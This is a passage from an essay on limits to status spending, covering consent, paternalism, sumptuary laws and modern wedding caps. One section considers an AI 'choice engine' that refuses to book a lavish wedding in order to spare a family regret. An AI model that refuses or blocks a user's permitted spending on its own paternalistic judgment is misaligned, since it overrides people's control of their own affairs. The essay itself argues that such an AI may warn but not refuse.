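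Even if all three premises are true of a group, its agreement can wrong people outside it. Schelling points out that racketeers enforcing a code of silence and companies organising a monopoly face the same problem as the hockey players, and that the rest of us may not want them to solve it.

### What each kind of consent can justify

Actual consent is the strongest kind of agreement. A family that signs a pledge to hold a plain wedding, knowing the penalty and free to refuse, has little to complain about if it breaks the pledge and has to pay the penalty. But the pledge binds only the families that sign it, and only to the terms they accepted.

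Majority consent is easier to get. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players left to themselves always skated without helmets but almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots. Such votes are good evidence that a rule would help most players, partly because secrecy lets them choose safety without looking timid. They do not show that the outvoted players consented. If the vote binds those players, it is because they joined a league that makes rules for its members, or because the procedure was fair. The case for binding an outvoted minority is therefore stronger in a club than among people who happen to live on the same street.

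Tacit consent means agreeing by conduct, for example by staying when one could leave. John Locke thought that merely travelling on a country's roads counted as tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. Tacit consent can justify a restaurant's dress code, because a customer who dislikes it can eat elsewhere. It can justify much less when leaving means giving up a job, a home or a religion.

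Kling made this point against Frank, who had imagined a libertarian deciding whether to join a society that taxed high earners to compensate those who ranked below them. Kling replied that the important word was "joining". He might well join on those terms, but he wanted to be able to change governments as easily as phone companies. One reader responded that the world has hundreds of governments and that a man of reasonable means could move to another. That may answer Kling, but Hume's peasant doesn't have the means to move.

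Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were rational and were asked. In *A New Contractarian View of Tax and Regulatory Policy*, Frank (1993) places his argument in the contractarian tradition, which asks what constraints self-interested people might deliberately impose on themselves. He acknowledges that conflicts arise when some workers don't share the concerns that drive the competition. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical consent in general, on the ground that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Hypothetical consent can show that a rule is sensible, and it matters a great deal when people can't be asked, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. But it is a poor substitute for actual consent when people can be asked and they refuse.

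### Two agreements about celebrations

In 1618 members of the Sephardic Jewish community of Fez, in Morocco, signed an agreement to limit their celebrations. In the Posen Library's abridged translation, *Takkanot Fez (Regulations of Fez)*, they explain that heavy taxes had impoverished many people, who were also wasting money on feasts. The rules allowed one feast for each betrothal, wedding, circumcision or redemption of a firstborn son. Hosts could invite only relatives, plus enough outsiders to bring the number to ten if the family was small. A groom could not serve his best men a fish meal on the day he left the bridal canopy, and only relatives could send food to a woman who had just given birth.

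The signatories swore an oath to keep the rules for ten years. Anyone who broke them would pay a fine to the congregation and lose their place in its religious life. The court and the community's leader could add whatever punishment they saw fit.

Nearly four centuries later, Agudath Israel of America, an Orthodox Jewish organisation, tried something similar. J. Weekly reported that a bare-bones Orthodox wedding in New York cost $35,000 and a fancy one as much as $150,000, and that a family might have ten children to marry off. Some parents took out second mortgages. In the early 2000s, 27 rabbis issued guidelines meant to cut the cost of a $35,000 wedding to less than $15,000. The guidelines allowed up to 400 adult guests, or 500 for very large families, with three courses, five musicians, $1,800 worth of flowers and no bar. The only penalty was that the rabbis who signed would not attend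 weddings that broke the rules.

That seems to have been too little. *A Study in Wedding Takanot Differences* (2008), on the blog Orthonomics, said that people had more or less ignored the guidelines, and a reader described lavish engagement parties and ten-piece bands. These are only impressions, and some families did comply. Chaim Dovid Zwiebel, an Agudath Israel official, described a wedding with about 300 people at the meal and many more invited only to the ceremony and dancing. The hosts saved considerable money, and guests thanked them for not taking up the whole evening.

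The Fez rules had stronger backing, although the oath doesn't show that people kept them. The people who signed in Fez made promises about their own feasts. In New York only the rabbis made a promise, so the guidelines were not an agreement among the competing families. The New York penalty was also much weaker. A family that cared more about its guests' admiration than about having a particular rabbi there could do without him or invite one who hadn't signed.

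The organisers had loosened earlier drafts after complaints, which probably made the guidelines easier to accept but reduced how much money they could save. Stricter rules, however, can leave the poorest families with expenses they might otherwise have avoided. The Orthonomics blogger compared the guidelines with newer ones from the Satmar Hasidic community, which limited a bride's jewellery to a watch, a pearl necklace, earrings and a ring without a diamond. She worried that families would treat this maximum as a minimum, because poor parents would find it hard to explain why their child's future spouse was not getting the watch or the necklace.

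Members of the New York community could refuse fairly easily. Rabbi Jacob Traub, who welcomed the guidelines, still told J. Weekly that people with money had every right to spend it as they liked. Zwiebel thought the guidelines applied just as much to the richest families, because modesty is a Jewish ideal. In an opinion piece for JTA, Rabbi Shmuly Yanklowitz granted that people have a secular right to spend as they wish but called very lavish celebrations contrary to Jewish values. An appeal to shared values can give a rich family a reason to comply even if the limit leaves it worse off, but it doesn't show that the family agreed to a penalty.

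Refusing was probably much harder in Fez. The rules covered every Jew in the city, so a man who had declined to sign would apparently still face punishment for holding a second feast. Exclusion was a severe threat to anyone who relied on the congregation for worship and company, so a signature is weaker evidence of free consent. Village agreements in Kyrgyzstan to limit ceremonies raise the same problem. When leaving is hard, a community can enforce its rules more easily, but staying is poor evidence of consent. The ten-year term in Fez helped somewhat, because it gave the community a date to reconsider the rules. But a child who was eight in 1618 could have grown up and married under an oath that someone else had sworn.

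## Whether limits on status spending are paternalistic

Consent can't justify enforcing the Fez rules against someone who was a child when others swore to follow them, so an enforcer would need another reason. Critics often object that such limits are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people against their will for their own good. Whether the objection is fair depends on the reason for the limit, and the same limit can have several.

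### Four grounds for one wedding cap

Suppose a town forbids families to spend more than 4,000 on a wedding, the price of a plain one in the earlier example. Paternalists would say that families misjudge what is good for them and need protection from debt and regret. Other supporters might say that a lavish wedding harms the neighbours by lowering their standing, or that the families agreed together to be bound. Perfectionists, who think the state should encourage worthy ways of living and discourage unworthy ones, would say that lavish weddings are shallow.

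Taken seriously, each ground leads to a different cap, as three unusual cases show.

| Ground for the cap | A lavish wedding the neighbours never hear about | A family that never agreed to the cap | A family that can easily afford a lavish wedding and will never regret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paternalism** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| **Harm to others** | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
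| **Joint decision** | Depends on the terms | Allowed | Forbidden if it agreed |
| **Perfectionism** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Who can make an exception also depends on the reason for the limit. If the reason is harm to neighbours, a family that fully compensates them should be free to exceed the limit. If the reason is a joint decision, the other families can release it from its promise. A paternalist or a perfectionist would not accept compensation or release as grounds for an exception.

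Supporters of limits often mix these grounds. In *Why Taxing Consumption?*, the philosopher Xavier Landes (2015) finds two kinds of paternalism in Frank's case for a progressive consumption tax. In the first, mental biases stop people from seeing what is good for them. In the second, people see what is good for them but can't get it alone, because they have to keep up with everyone else's spending.

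Only the first is clearly paternalism. The second resembles Mill's nine-hour day, where a law gives workers something they already want. The tax helps families who would like everyone to spend less. It overrides the wishes of families who would rather keep competing, but mainly for the benefit of other people. According to a critique published by the Cato Institute, Frank told a US House committee that his tax would be good for the high spenders who paid it. Even that claim is not necessarily paternalistic, because high spenders may also want everyone to spend less, which none of them can arrange alone.

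### Whether lower standing is a harm

Mill's harm principle allows society to use force against people only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that once people have met their obligations to the state and to individuals, how they spend their income is their own concern. By this principle, a cap on status spending can be imposed on families that never agreed to it only if it prevents harm to others.

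In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) argues that status spending often harms other people. His argument depends on a distinction between psychological and tangible losses, which he had set out in a 2004 lecture. He imagines some people who enjoy wearing purple shirts and would pay $1,000 in total for the right to do so, and others who can't stand seeing them and would pay $2,000 to avoid it. Frank doesn't think this is enough to justify a ban, even though one would apparently do more good than harm, because the freedom to choose one's clothes is worth more than any particular shirt, and because the offended people may get used to purple. He thinks people might also get used to living in a house that looks small next to the neighbours'. Even if they can't, he says, it may be best to let them deal with the problem themselves, since acting on such complaints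 could invite more.

Other losses remain even if people stop minding them. Frank points out that a driver's odds of dying in a collision are roughly five times higher if the other vehicle is a very large SUV, so a family may buy a heavier car simply because other people have. He also gives the example of parents who pay more for a house to get a decent school, which is another tangible loss.

Frank and two colleagues compared 181 American school districts in 2000 to test whether spending at the top drives up what other families pay. They measured inequality as the ratio of family income at the 95th percentile to median family income. After allowing for median income, the share of retired people and school spending, they found that the median house price was about $38,000 higher for each one-point rise in this ratio. In Danville, Indiana, where the ratio was 4.6, the median house cost about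 $131,000. In Mount Vernon, Illinois, where it was 2.0, the median house cost about $62,000, even though its median income was $10,000 higher. But Danville is about 20 miles from Indianapolis, and the researchers did not allow for distance to a large city. The results fit Frank's account, but they don't show that spending by the rich caused the difference.

Even a tangible loss doesn't always give someone a right to protection. Mill wrote that whoever wins a competitive examination, or succeeds in an overcrowded profession, benefits from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. He thought society owed the losers nothing unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A family outbid for a house near a good school seems to be in much the same position as a candidate who loses a competitive examination.

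Mill defended letting people compete because he thought it served the general interest. That is plausible for examinations that select good doctors, but much less plausible for a contest that leaves everyone poorer and ranked as before. The harm principle therefore can't settle the argument about status by itself, because someone first has to show that the contest is mostly waste.

Critics of limits also say that one person's envy gives them no claim over what another person buys. Landes (2013), in *Positional Concerns and Institutions*, largely agrees. Even if envy is always wrong, he argues, it doesn't follow that the state should act against it. Most people think cheating on a spouse is wrong but don't want the state to hunt down everyone who does it. And if envy is a character flaw, perhaps the envious person should change, not the neighbour. But Landes warns against dismissing every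 complaint as envy, since a worker who resents the promotion of the boss's son may have a fair complaint. He thinks the best reasons for regulation are wasted resources and the effects on people's living conditions.

By Frank's own distinction, the harm argument is weaker for weddings than for housing, because the neighbours in the wedding example lose only standing. It would be stronger in a place where a plain wedding made people doubt a family's credit or its children's prospects, since a bad reputation can lose someone a job as well as hurt their pride. Frank quotes Adam Smith's remark that an eighteenth-century labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would assume that only very bad conduct could make anyone so poor.

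### Whose preferences count

Weighing these losses also requires deciding which preferences should count. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that people who add up everyone's preferences should leave out antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt another.

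Dworkin excluded a wider group, which he called external preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that these are about what other people do or get, while personal preferences are about what I do or get. Counting external preferences gives some people more than their share of influence. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert, and Cara, who isn't going, wants Ann to have it. If Cara's wish counts, Ann's interest counts twice and Ben's once.

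A neighbour's wish that another family would hold a plain wedding looks like an external preference, and perhaps an envious one, but it need not be malicious. Parents may worry that their own child's wedding will look shabby and still wish the other family well. Hopkins's model represents the dislike of being behind separately from the enjoyment of being ahead, so a theory could count the first and ignore the second.

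Dworkin's line between personal and external preferences is also hard to draw for positional goods, because a wish to have the better house is about both one's own house and the neighbor's. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones separately. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) suggests counting the happiness people actually feel about other people's lives, but not a bare preference about those lives. Ng was writing about altruism, but if his rule also covers unpleasant feelings, it would count the distress of the family next door but not the preference of a stranger who merely disapproves of big weddings.

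The dispute over whether to count people's wish for rank has little effect on how much the race wastes. If two families both hold lavish weddings, they spend 20,000 in total, and if both hold plain ones, they spend 8,000. Neither family outshines the other in either case, so the race wastes 12,000 even if the wish for rank counts.

The same is true of the income tax described earlier. A government that respects the wish for rank subtracts aB, the part of the benefit of consumption that comes from getting ahead, because other people's losses cancel it. A paternalistic government also subtracts aB, because it sees no value in rank. Both are left with (1 − a)B, so both set the tax at rate a.

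*Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) uses a much more general model and finds that the best tax rules for the two kinds of government are often very similar. The working-paper version singles out the case where everyone compares themselves with the average and cares equally about the comparison, as the simple calculation also assumes.

Giving the neighbours' hurt feelings no weight changes the justification for the cap, because we can then hardly say that it protects them from harm. The remaining benefit is that each family keeps 6,000 it would have chosen to spend, which is a paternalistic reason for the cap unless the families agreed to it. Critics who dismiss status concerns as envy therefore have a good reply to Frank's argument from harm, but they have not shown that the money is well spent.

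### Condemning luxury as unworthy

A perfectionist can argue for limits on status spending without showing that the spending makes anyone worse off in their own eyes. In *Is luxury tax justifiable?*, the philosopher Hyunseop Kim (2022) makes three objections to a tax meant to steer people away from luxuries on the grounds that luxuries are shallow. Each objection applies even if the one before it fails.

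1. The government probably can't tell which goods are worthless, because people buy the same thing for different reasons and use it in different ways.
2. Even if it could, steering people towards better goods would make the choice less their own. Many people develop their tastes, build relationships and express who they are through what they buy, so part of the value of a purchase depends on how they came to make it.
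3. Even if the tax made people better off overall, it would insult them by implying that they can't run their own lives. Citizens should be able to give one another the reasons for a tax openly, and this reason would be condescending.

Weddings illustrate the second objection well, since a couple may use the food, music and guest list to show where they come from and what they believe. A cap wouldn't stop them from doing this, but it would limit how much they could do.

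However, a family that spends 10,000 only because its neighbours did isn't freely expressing itself either. Kim answers that copying may not be a sign of status-seeking. People may see what the rich have, learn that some of it is useful, and buy a cheaper version. That must often be true of household appliances, but it is a poor explanation for the TikTok users who would have paid for everyone to quit.

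Whether a cap is insulting, as the third objection claims, depends on the reason for it. Telling a family that its wedding is costly for the neighbours doesn't imply that the family has bad taste or can't think. When Zwiebel defended the New York wedding guidelines by appealing to modesty, he was speaking to people who already accepted modesty as a religious ideal, but a state with citizens of many faiths and none can't assume that they all share it.

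Perfectionism may also be an unstated part of other arguments. Landes suspects that Frank's case for efficiency rests partly on an ascetic ideal, because Frank treats so much consumption as waste and puts so much weight on family and friends. Frank can reply that he classifies goods by how people answer surveys, not by what he admires. But this reply works only if he also accepts inconvenient answers, such as a finding that people are as competitive about their children's achievements as about their cars.

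### An AI that predicts regret

One traditional argument against paternalism is that people know their own lives better than any official. That argument gets weaker if an AI system can predict a person's regrets more accurately than that person can.

In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes "choice engines", which use information about a person to recommend choices. For a retirement plan, a moderately paternalistic engine might ask whether the person is sure or require extra clicks, while a highly paternalistic one might allow only the plan it rates best. Sunstein mostly wants to keep people free to choose. He favors personalized advice because uniform measures often affect the wrong people. For example, calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. A cap on wedding spending has the same fault, since it restricts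 a family that would love a big party as much as one that would regret it for years.

Better predictions would not end the race, though. AI advice can help people who are impatient or badly informed, but the families in the wedding example are neither. A lavish wedding is each family's better choice whatever the neighbours do. An adviser that served only one family and predicted its regrets perfectly would therefore recommend a lavish wedding, and the neighbours' own adviser would recommend the same to them.

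In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) says that choice engines could also help reduce the harm people do to others. But an engine that steers a family towards a plain wedding for the neighbours' sake isn't paternalistic, and its advice no longer serves only the family. The family should know that before asking for advice.

Suppose, then, that the AI really is trying to protect the family from itself, and correctly predicts that the debt will make them miserable. Mill thought anyone could seize a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge was only risky, an adult in a normal state of mind should get a warning and then be free to cross. Families usually plan weddings for months, and regret is rarely certain, so Mill's reasoning supports letting the AI warn the family but not letting it refuse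 the spending.

In *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they do with their bodies or property. A surgeon who knows more than the patient still needs permission to operate. On this view, a more accurate AI would give better advice but have no more right to impose it.

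Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, objects even to engines that leave every option open. It argues that Mill valued choosing partly because it develops people's judgment, which weakens if they don't use it. Someone who always accepts good recommendations may eventually be unable to tell when the recommendations are bad. The reply cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice assignments but 17 per cent worse on exams without it. Schoolwork differs from deciding what matters in life, and advice on one wedding is unlikely to damage anyone's judgment. The worry is more serious if the same system also advises on the family's house, schools and jobs.

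The essay also asks who decides what counts as a bias. A wish for a grand wedding could reflect a failure of self-control or a sincere view about what money is for, and an engine that corrects biases has to classify it as one or the other.

Predictions can also change what they predict. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could take one box or two. They heard that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B if it predicted they would take only that box, and otherwise had left it empty. The contents were fixed, so taking both boxes would always pay more, but some people took only Box B and gave up a guaranteed reward. The prediction affected their choice, though philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether that choice is a mistake when the predictor is reliable. Similarly, a family that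 hears it will regret its wedding may enjoy the day less, and if the AI blocks the wedding, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, asks when a system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's long-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good. It leaves both questions open. An AI enforcing a cap on wedding spending can avoid them if the families jointly agreed to the cap, because it can hold each family to its promise without a theory of flourishing.

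Mill thought people should generally keep promises they make to each other, except a promise to sell oneself into slavery, because it gives up all future freedom. A ten-year limit on wedding spending is far from that case, but giving an AI permanent control over all of a family's spending would be much closer to it.

If a family has agreed with its neighbours to limit wedding spending and an AI refuses to book it a lavish wedding, the family cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the AI is enforcing the agreement or protecting the family from regret. The family could find out by asking all its neighbours to release it from the agreement. If they did and the AI still refused, the AI would be acting paternalistically.

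## Sumptuary laws and whom they served

For centuries, European governments limited status spending through sumptuary laws, which restricted what people could wear, eat, display or spend on ceremonies. They mostly did so without asking the people whose spending they limited. The earliest known medieval example is Genoa's 1157 restriction on wearing fur. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) documents 1,181 such laws passed across Europe between 1100 and 1850, and there were certainly more.

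Some sumptuary laws were very detailed. The historian Laurel Wilson's *Common Threads* (2016) cites a Florentine law of 1356 that forbade women to wear buttons without buttonholes. A French law of 1294 let a baron with an income of 6,000 livres have four sets of clothes a year, in cloth costing up to 25 sols an aune (roughly a yard). A rich townsman could pay up to 12½ sols an aune, and his wife up to 16. An English law of 1363 covered everyone from knights down to oxherds. It let townsmen dress like esquires, who ranked just below knights, if they owned goods worth five times the esquire's yearly income from land.

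Japan had similar laws under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from the early 1600s to the 1860s. The shoguns limited a lord's wedding to ten horses and twenty standard-bearers, and they banned satin for samurai in their own service. In *The Restrictive Laws of Clothing in the Edo Period*, Nishimura (1980) found that clothing rules from 1615 to 1866 served to maintain the hierarchy of samurai, farmers, artisans and merchants.

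### Equal caps and reserved luxuries

Some sumptuary laws set the same cap for everyone. Under Edward III, England limited people of every rank to two courses at dinner, or three on the main feast days. Many others reserved luxuries for a particular rank. From 1483, only the English king and his close family could wear cloth of gold or purple silk. Italian cities often combined the two approaches, limiting what women could wear but exempting the wives of knights, doctors and lawyers.

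The earlier example of two families' weddings shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a law lets the first family hold a lavish wedding but makes the second hold a plain one.

| | First family | Neighbours | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No law** | −10,000 | −10,000 | −20,000 |
| **The same cap for both** | −4,000 | −4,000 | −8,000 |
| **Lavish weddings reserved for the first family** | −2,000 | −12,000 | −14,000 |

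Reserving lavish weddings for one family reduces waste, but the neighbours end up 2,000 worse off than with no law because they can no longer defend their standing. That family does better than it would under an equal cap, so if it writes the law, it has a good reason to exempt itself.

### Why elites passed the laws

Desierto and Koyama's model explains why sumptuary laws spread and later disappeared. It has two groups, an elite and the commoners just below it. If total income is Y and the elite takes a share τ, the elite has τY to spend and the commoners have (1 − τ)Y. Both groups buy ordinary goods and, once income is high enough, status goods such as fine clothes.

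The elite cares about the gap between its own status goods and the commoners'. It can widen the gap by buying more or by passing a law that makes commoners buy less. If it passes a law, the commoners decide whether to obey, knowing that officials may catch and fine them. Enforcement has a fixed cost, and it costs more if commoners disobey, because officials have more clothes to inspect. Each group anticipates what the other will do, so the outcome depends on income:

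- **Low income:** Commoners can't afford status goods, so the elite doesn't need a law.
- **Middle income:** Commoners can afford some status goods, but not the cost of breaking a law as well. A law works, so the elite passes one.
- **High income:** Commoners can afford both the goods and the risk of a fine. Enforcement becomes expensive and no longer protects the gap, so the elite spends its money on finer clothes instead.

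The model therefore predicts that sumptuary laws become more common as income rises, and then less common as it rises further. This pattern should be clearer where τ is lower. An elite that takes most of a country's income can easily outspend everyone else, while one that takes less has rivals who can spend nearly as much. So republics should respond to rising incomes with more sumptuary laws than despots do.

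### Testing the model on Italian cities

Across European countries, sumptuary laws were most common at middling incomes, as the model predicts. But this is only a correlation, and estimates of medieval incomes are poor, with none for Germany before 1500. The relationship also becomes less certain when Desierto and Koyama allow for lasting differences between countries.

Desierto and Koyama found a better test in Italy, where plague kept returning after the Black Death of 1347–1352. Each outbreak killed workers, and the survivors could demand higher wages. Using more than 300 laws from over 40 Italian cities between 1100 and 1500, they estimated that one outbreak in the previous two decades raised the number of new sumptuary laws by about 20%. Before 1348, the cities that later had the most outbreaks had passed these laws at about the same rate as the others, so they probably weren't just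 more inclined to pass them. The effect was strong in republics but weak or absent in cities under a single ruler.

This is fairly good evidence that rising incomes led to more laws, although plague may have changed people's attitudes as well as their wages. The results still hold when Desierto and Koyama leave out the Black Death and the fifty years after it.

The evidence for the later decline is weaker, because the Italian data stop in 1500. In France the number of laws rose and then fell as incomes grew, and officials struggled to enforce them as shops sold a wider range of goods. But Japan's laws ended with the Meiji Restoration, the political revolution that overthrew the shoguns in 1868, rather than fading gradually.

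A more basic limitation is that the data usually record when a government passed a law but not what it prohibited, so they don't show whether it targeted ambitious merchants or showy aristocrats. The historian Diane Owen Hughes, whom Wilson discusses, suggested that Italian city governments used sumptuary laws to contain aristocratic display. That could also explain why republics passed more of them than despots did. The many exemptions for knights fit Desierto and Koyama's account better, but the motive may have differed from city to city.

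### Informers, tailors and licences

Governments had too few officials to inspect everyone's clothes, so they relied on other people to help enforce sumptuary laws. French laws gave informers part of the fine, and in eighteenth-century Sweden, according to Hansen (2025), fines could go to the state, the parish church or the informer. Florence fined the tailor who made a forbidden garment more than the person who owned it. In Faenza, a member of each guild had to read the law aloud to the other members at least every six months. Some laws required families to submit a wedding guest list days in advance.

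Enforcement was often an unpopular job. In 1427 Florence couldn't find citizens willing to serve on its sumptuary board and had to reassign other officials to it. The city also sold exemptions, letting people register forbidden garments for a fee as early as 1290. By 1373 the items it had once called "forbidden ornaments" were officially taxable. Florence sometimes brought back stricter laws, but it eventually settled on licences. A licence raises money and may discourage some spending, but it also lets the rich buy the right to outshine everyone else.

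The English law of 1363 had no stated penalty and lasted less than two years. British History Online's *Edward III* (2005), an edition of parliamentary records, describes how the House of Commons had it repealed in 1365. The Commons asked that men be free to decide how they and their wives, children and servants dressed and ate.

Wilson concludes from such cases that medieval sumptuary laws were mainly symbolic. She thinks lawmakers wanted to affirm virtue and social order, and neither expected nor achieved much change in behaviour. Desierto and Koyama think the laws had more effect. They cite a study of 160 wills left by late medieval English artisans, only one of which mentioned a possibly illegal item, a silk girdle. Wilson objects that wills often contain too little information about people's status to show what the law allowed them to wear. This is a serious problem for the study. Artisans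 may also have had no silk because they couldn't afford it.

The evidence from Württemberg, a duchy in south-western Germany, is much better. In *Consumption, Social Capital, and the "Industrious Revolution" in Early Modern Germany*, the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie used a register of clothing fines from the town of Wildberg. Between February 1713 and February 1714, officials fined 110 people in a community of about 1,300. They recorded 218 forbidden garments, mostly small items of silk or calico. The average fine for a woman was 6 kreuzer, more than a maidservant earned in six days.

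People in Wildberg also risked humiliation. In 1682 the pastor inspected a barber-surgeon in front of several women and told him to remove a small ribbon from his collar. The resulting feud lasted nine years. In 1687 the local church court refused poor relief to a widow because her son and daughter had dressed above their station, reasoning that they could probably afford to support her.

The Wildberg register shows that the law was enforced and that at least one person in twelve was caught breaking it that year. It can't show how many others obeyed for fear of a fine. Ogilvie also cites a study of 444 household inventories from the Württemberg village of Laichingen, which found widespread compliance until the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Bright colours and exotic fabrics became common in women's clothes only after about 1800, once the clothing laws had gone. The timing suggests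 that the laws limited what people wore, though Ogilvie acknowledges that such studies are small and don't separate the effect of the laws from other causes.

Wilson and Ogilvie may both be right, because they describe different places and periods. A thirteenth-century king had little chance of knowing what people wore in a distant town. In eighteenth-century Wildberg, the enforcers lived among the people they fined and knew everyone's rank.

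### New fashions and forbidden fruit

People also evaded the laws by inventing fashions that the rules didn't cover. Florentine women wore an expensive fur called *lattizi*, or "milky". Nobody knows which animal it came from, and the historian Carole Collier Frick suspects that women may have invented the name to get around the law. In Japan, a crackdown on showy clothes in the 1680s led people to prefer subtler designs and more refined techniques, according to the online Samurai Archives article *Sumptuary regulations*. If the subtler clothes cost as much as the showy ones, the crackdown didn't save people money.

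The evidence for this kind of evasion is fairly strong, since it comes from several countries and includes complaints from people who saw it happen. Lawmakers' complaints are less reliable. In the English sumptuary law of 1463, lawmakers complained that people had ignored the earlier laws, though none had been in force for about a century.

The popular history website Brewminate repeats a bolder claim, that banning luxuries made people want them more. This is plausible, because a fabric that only nobles may wear becomes a clear sign of nobility. But people buying forbidden goods doesn't prove it, because they may have wanted them just as much before the ban. Better evidence would be a jump in the price of a newly forbidden fabric while the price of similar fabrics stayed the same. The Laichingen inventories don't support the claim either, since luxuries spread there after the bans ended.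 They don't disprove it, though, because the bans could have made people want luxuries more while also making luxuries too risky to buy.

### Official reasons and actual burdens

Lawmakers usually said sumptuary laws served the common good. In a 1420 law, lawmakers in Palermo condemned excess as contrary to scripture and harmful to the republic. Other lawmakers blamed luxury for crime, or complained that people who spent their money on clothes couldn't pay their taxes.

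Worries about ruin had some basis. Clothes were often a household's largest expense after necessities, and families sometimes put a large part of their wealth into them. The preacher Fra Bernardino claimed that some Florentine women spent more than 60 florins on a pair of shoes, when a skilled worker earned about 37 florins a year, though very few women can have spent that much.

However, a wish to preserve rank explains these rules better than a fear of poverty does. The laws exempted knights from limits placed on merchants, though an expensive wardrobe could ruin either, and they barred even a rich duke from wearing purple silk he could afford.

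Sumptuary laws also served interests other than preserving rank. Ogilvie found that employers in Württemberg wanted servants to dress plainly so they would have less reason to ask for higher wages. Guild masters wanted protection from foreign cloth, and husbands wanted help resisting their wives' and daughters' demands for new fashions. One legislator argued in 1621 that laws could rule women when their husbands could not.

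Sumptuary laws fell heavily on women. Italian laws mostly regulated women's clothes, and 100 of the 110 people fined in Wildberg were female. Local courts also punished women for spending their own earnings in public. In 1684 Barbara Müller stayed in a village tavern past closing time and remarked that she could earn 3 batzen in a quarter of an hour, so it didn't matter if she spent something. The village court sentenced her to three days and nights in a house of discipline.

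Sumptuary laws restricted what people could wear, while dress codes required religious minorities to wear something that identified them as outsiders, such as a special hat for Jews. Wilson argues that authorities enforced dress codes more readily because they were disciplining outsiders rather than themselves. In the Ottoman Empire, where only Muslims could wear yellow, the authorities executed a Christian beggar for wearing yellow slippers that a charitable Muslim had given him.

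### Adam Smith's objection

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith called sumptuary laws the "highest impertinence and presumption" of kings and ministers. He thought rulers were the biggest spendthrifts in society and should look after their own spending, since they could safely trust private people with theirs. If the rulers' extravagance did not ruin the state, he argued, their subjects' never would.

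This is a good answer to rulers who claimed to be saving their subjects from ruin. It is weaker against the argument that status spending harms other people, because families can each manage their own money sensibly and still be stuck in wasteful competition.

Smith's complaint about the rulers is harder to answer. Kings and nobles competed for status too, and were usually ahead. A king who restricts what everyone else can wear while he wears cloth of gold is using the law to win the competition, even if his subjects also save some money.

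### Limits among equals

Elites have used sumptuary laws to restrict status displays by those below them, sometimes for generations. But enforcement tends to be expensive or intrusive, and to fall hardest on people with little say in the rules. A new limit on status spending would probably have both problems if an elite wrote the rules and exempted itself.

The record is much less informative about limits that equals choose for themselves, because it contains few clear examples. In republican Rome, senators may have supported sumptuary laws partly to restrain one another, since one senator's extravagance put pressure on the rest to match it. But the senators were equal only to one another, not to other Romans. The Jewish community of Fez came closer with its oath to limit celebrations, though nobody knows how well people kept it. England's law of 1363 began as a petition from the knights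 and townsmen in the Commons, who were among the people it restricted. They changed their minds at the next parliament, but the law also regulated the clothes of oxherds and women, who had no vote either time.

The failures of sumptuary laws therefore don't mean that an equal cap must fail too. An equal cap would still need enforcing, since each family gains by breaking it. But the neighbours in the wedding example would vote to keep the cap, and to repeal a law that reserves lavish weddings for the first family.

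## Modern limits on weddings and private tutoring

Medieval records can't show whether an equal cap on celebrations saves families money. Central Asia offers better evidence, because neighbouring Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan have similar traditions of lavish family celebrations but have limited them in very different ways. In 2008 Tajikistan set national limits on weddings and sent police to count guests. A few years later, two districts in Kyrgyzstan's southern Osh region set local limits and relied mainly on villagers to shun families that broke them.

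*Regulating Ceremonial Spending* (Aldashev and Danzer, 2026) uses household surveys from both countries to estimate what each approach achieved. The surveys also suggest why people wanted limits. About a third of households hold at least one celebration a year, and a Tajik wedding can easily cost more than a household's annual income. Poor families spend almost as much as richer ones. A household with 10 per cent more income spends only about 1 per cent more on ceremonies in Tajikistan, and 2.4 per cent more in Kyrgyzstan. Households also spend more where their neighbours do, which is consistent with families trying to keep up but could also reflect shared local prices and customs.

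### Police at the wedding in Tajikistan

The Tajik law limited weddings to 150 guests and four cars in the procession, and it restricted the meal and the length of the party. Breaking it cost about $580, more than a third of what an average wedding cost before the law. But the law didn't limit spending directly, so a family could still pay more for each guest or each car.

Aldashev and Danzer used one survey from before the law, in 2007, and two from after it, in 2009 and 2011. They first compared the change in wedding spending with the change in spending on other ceremonies, such as birthdays and funerals. Rising incomes or prices would not distort this comparison if they affected all ceremonies equally. Spending on weddings fell by about 13 per cent relative to spending on the other ceremonies.

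They then split the sample by whether a village or town had a police station, as about half did. Relative wedding spending fell by about 20 per cent in places with a station and showed no clear change in places without one. Comparing the two kinds of place directly, they estimated the effect of having a police station at about 26 per cent.

### Local limits in Kyrgyzstan

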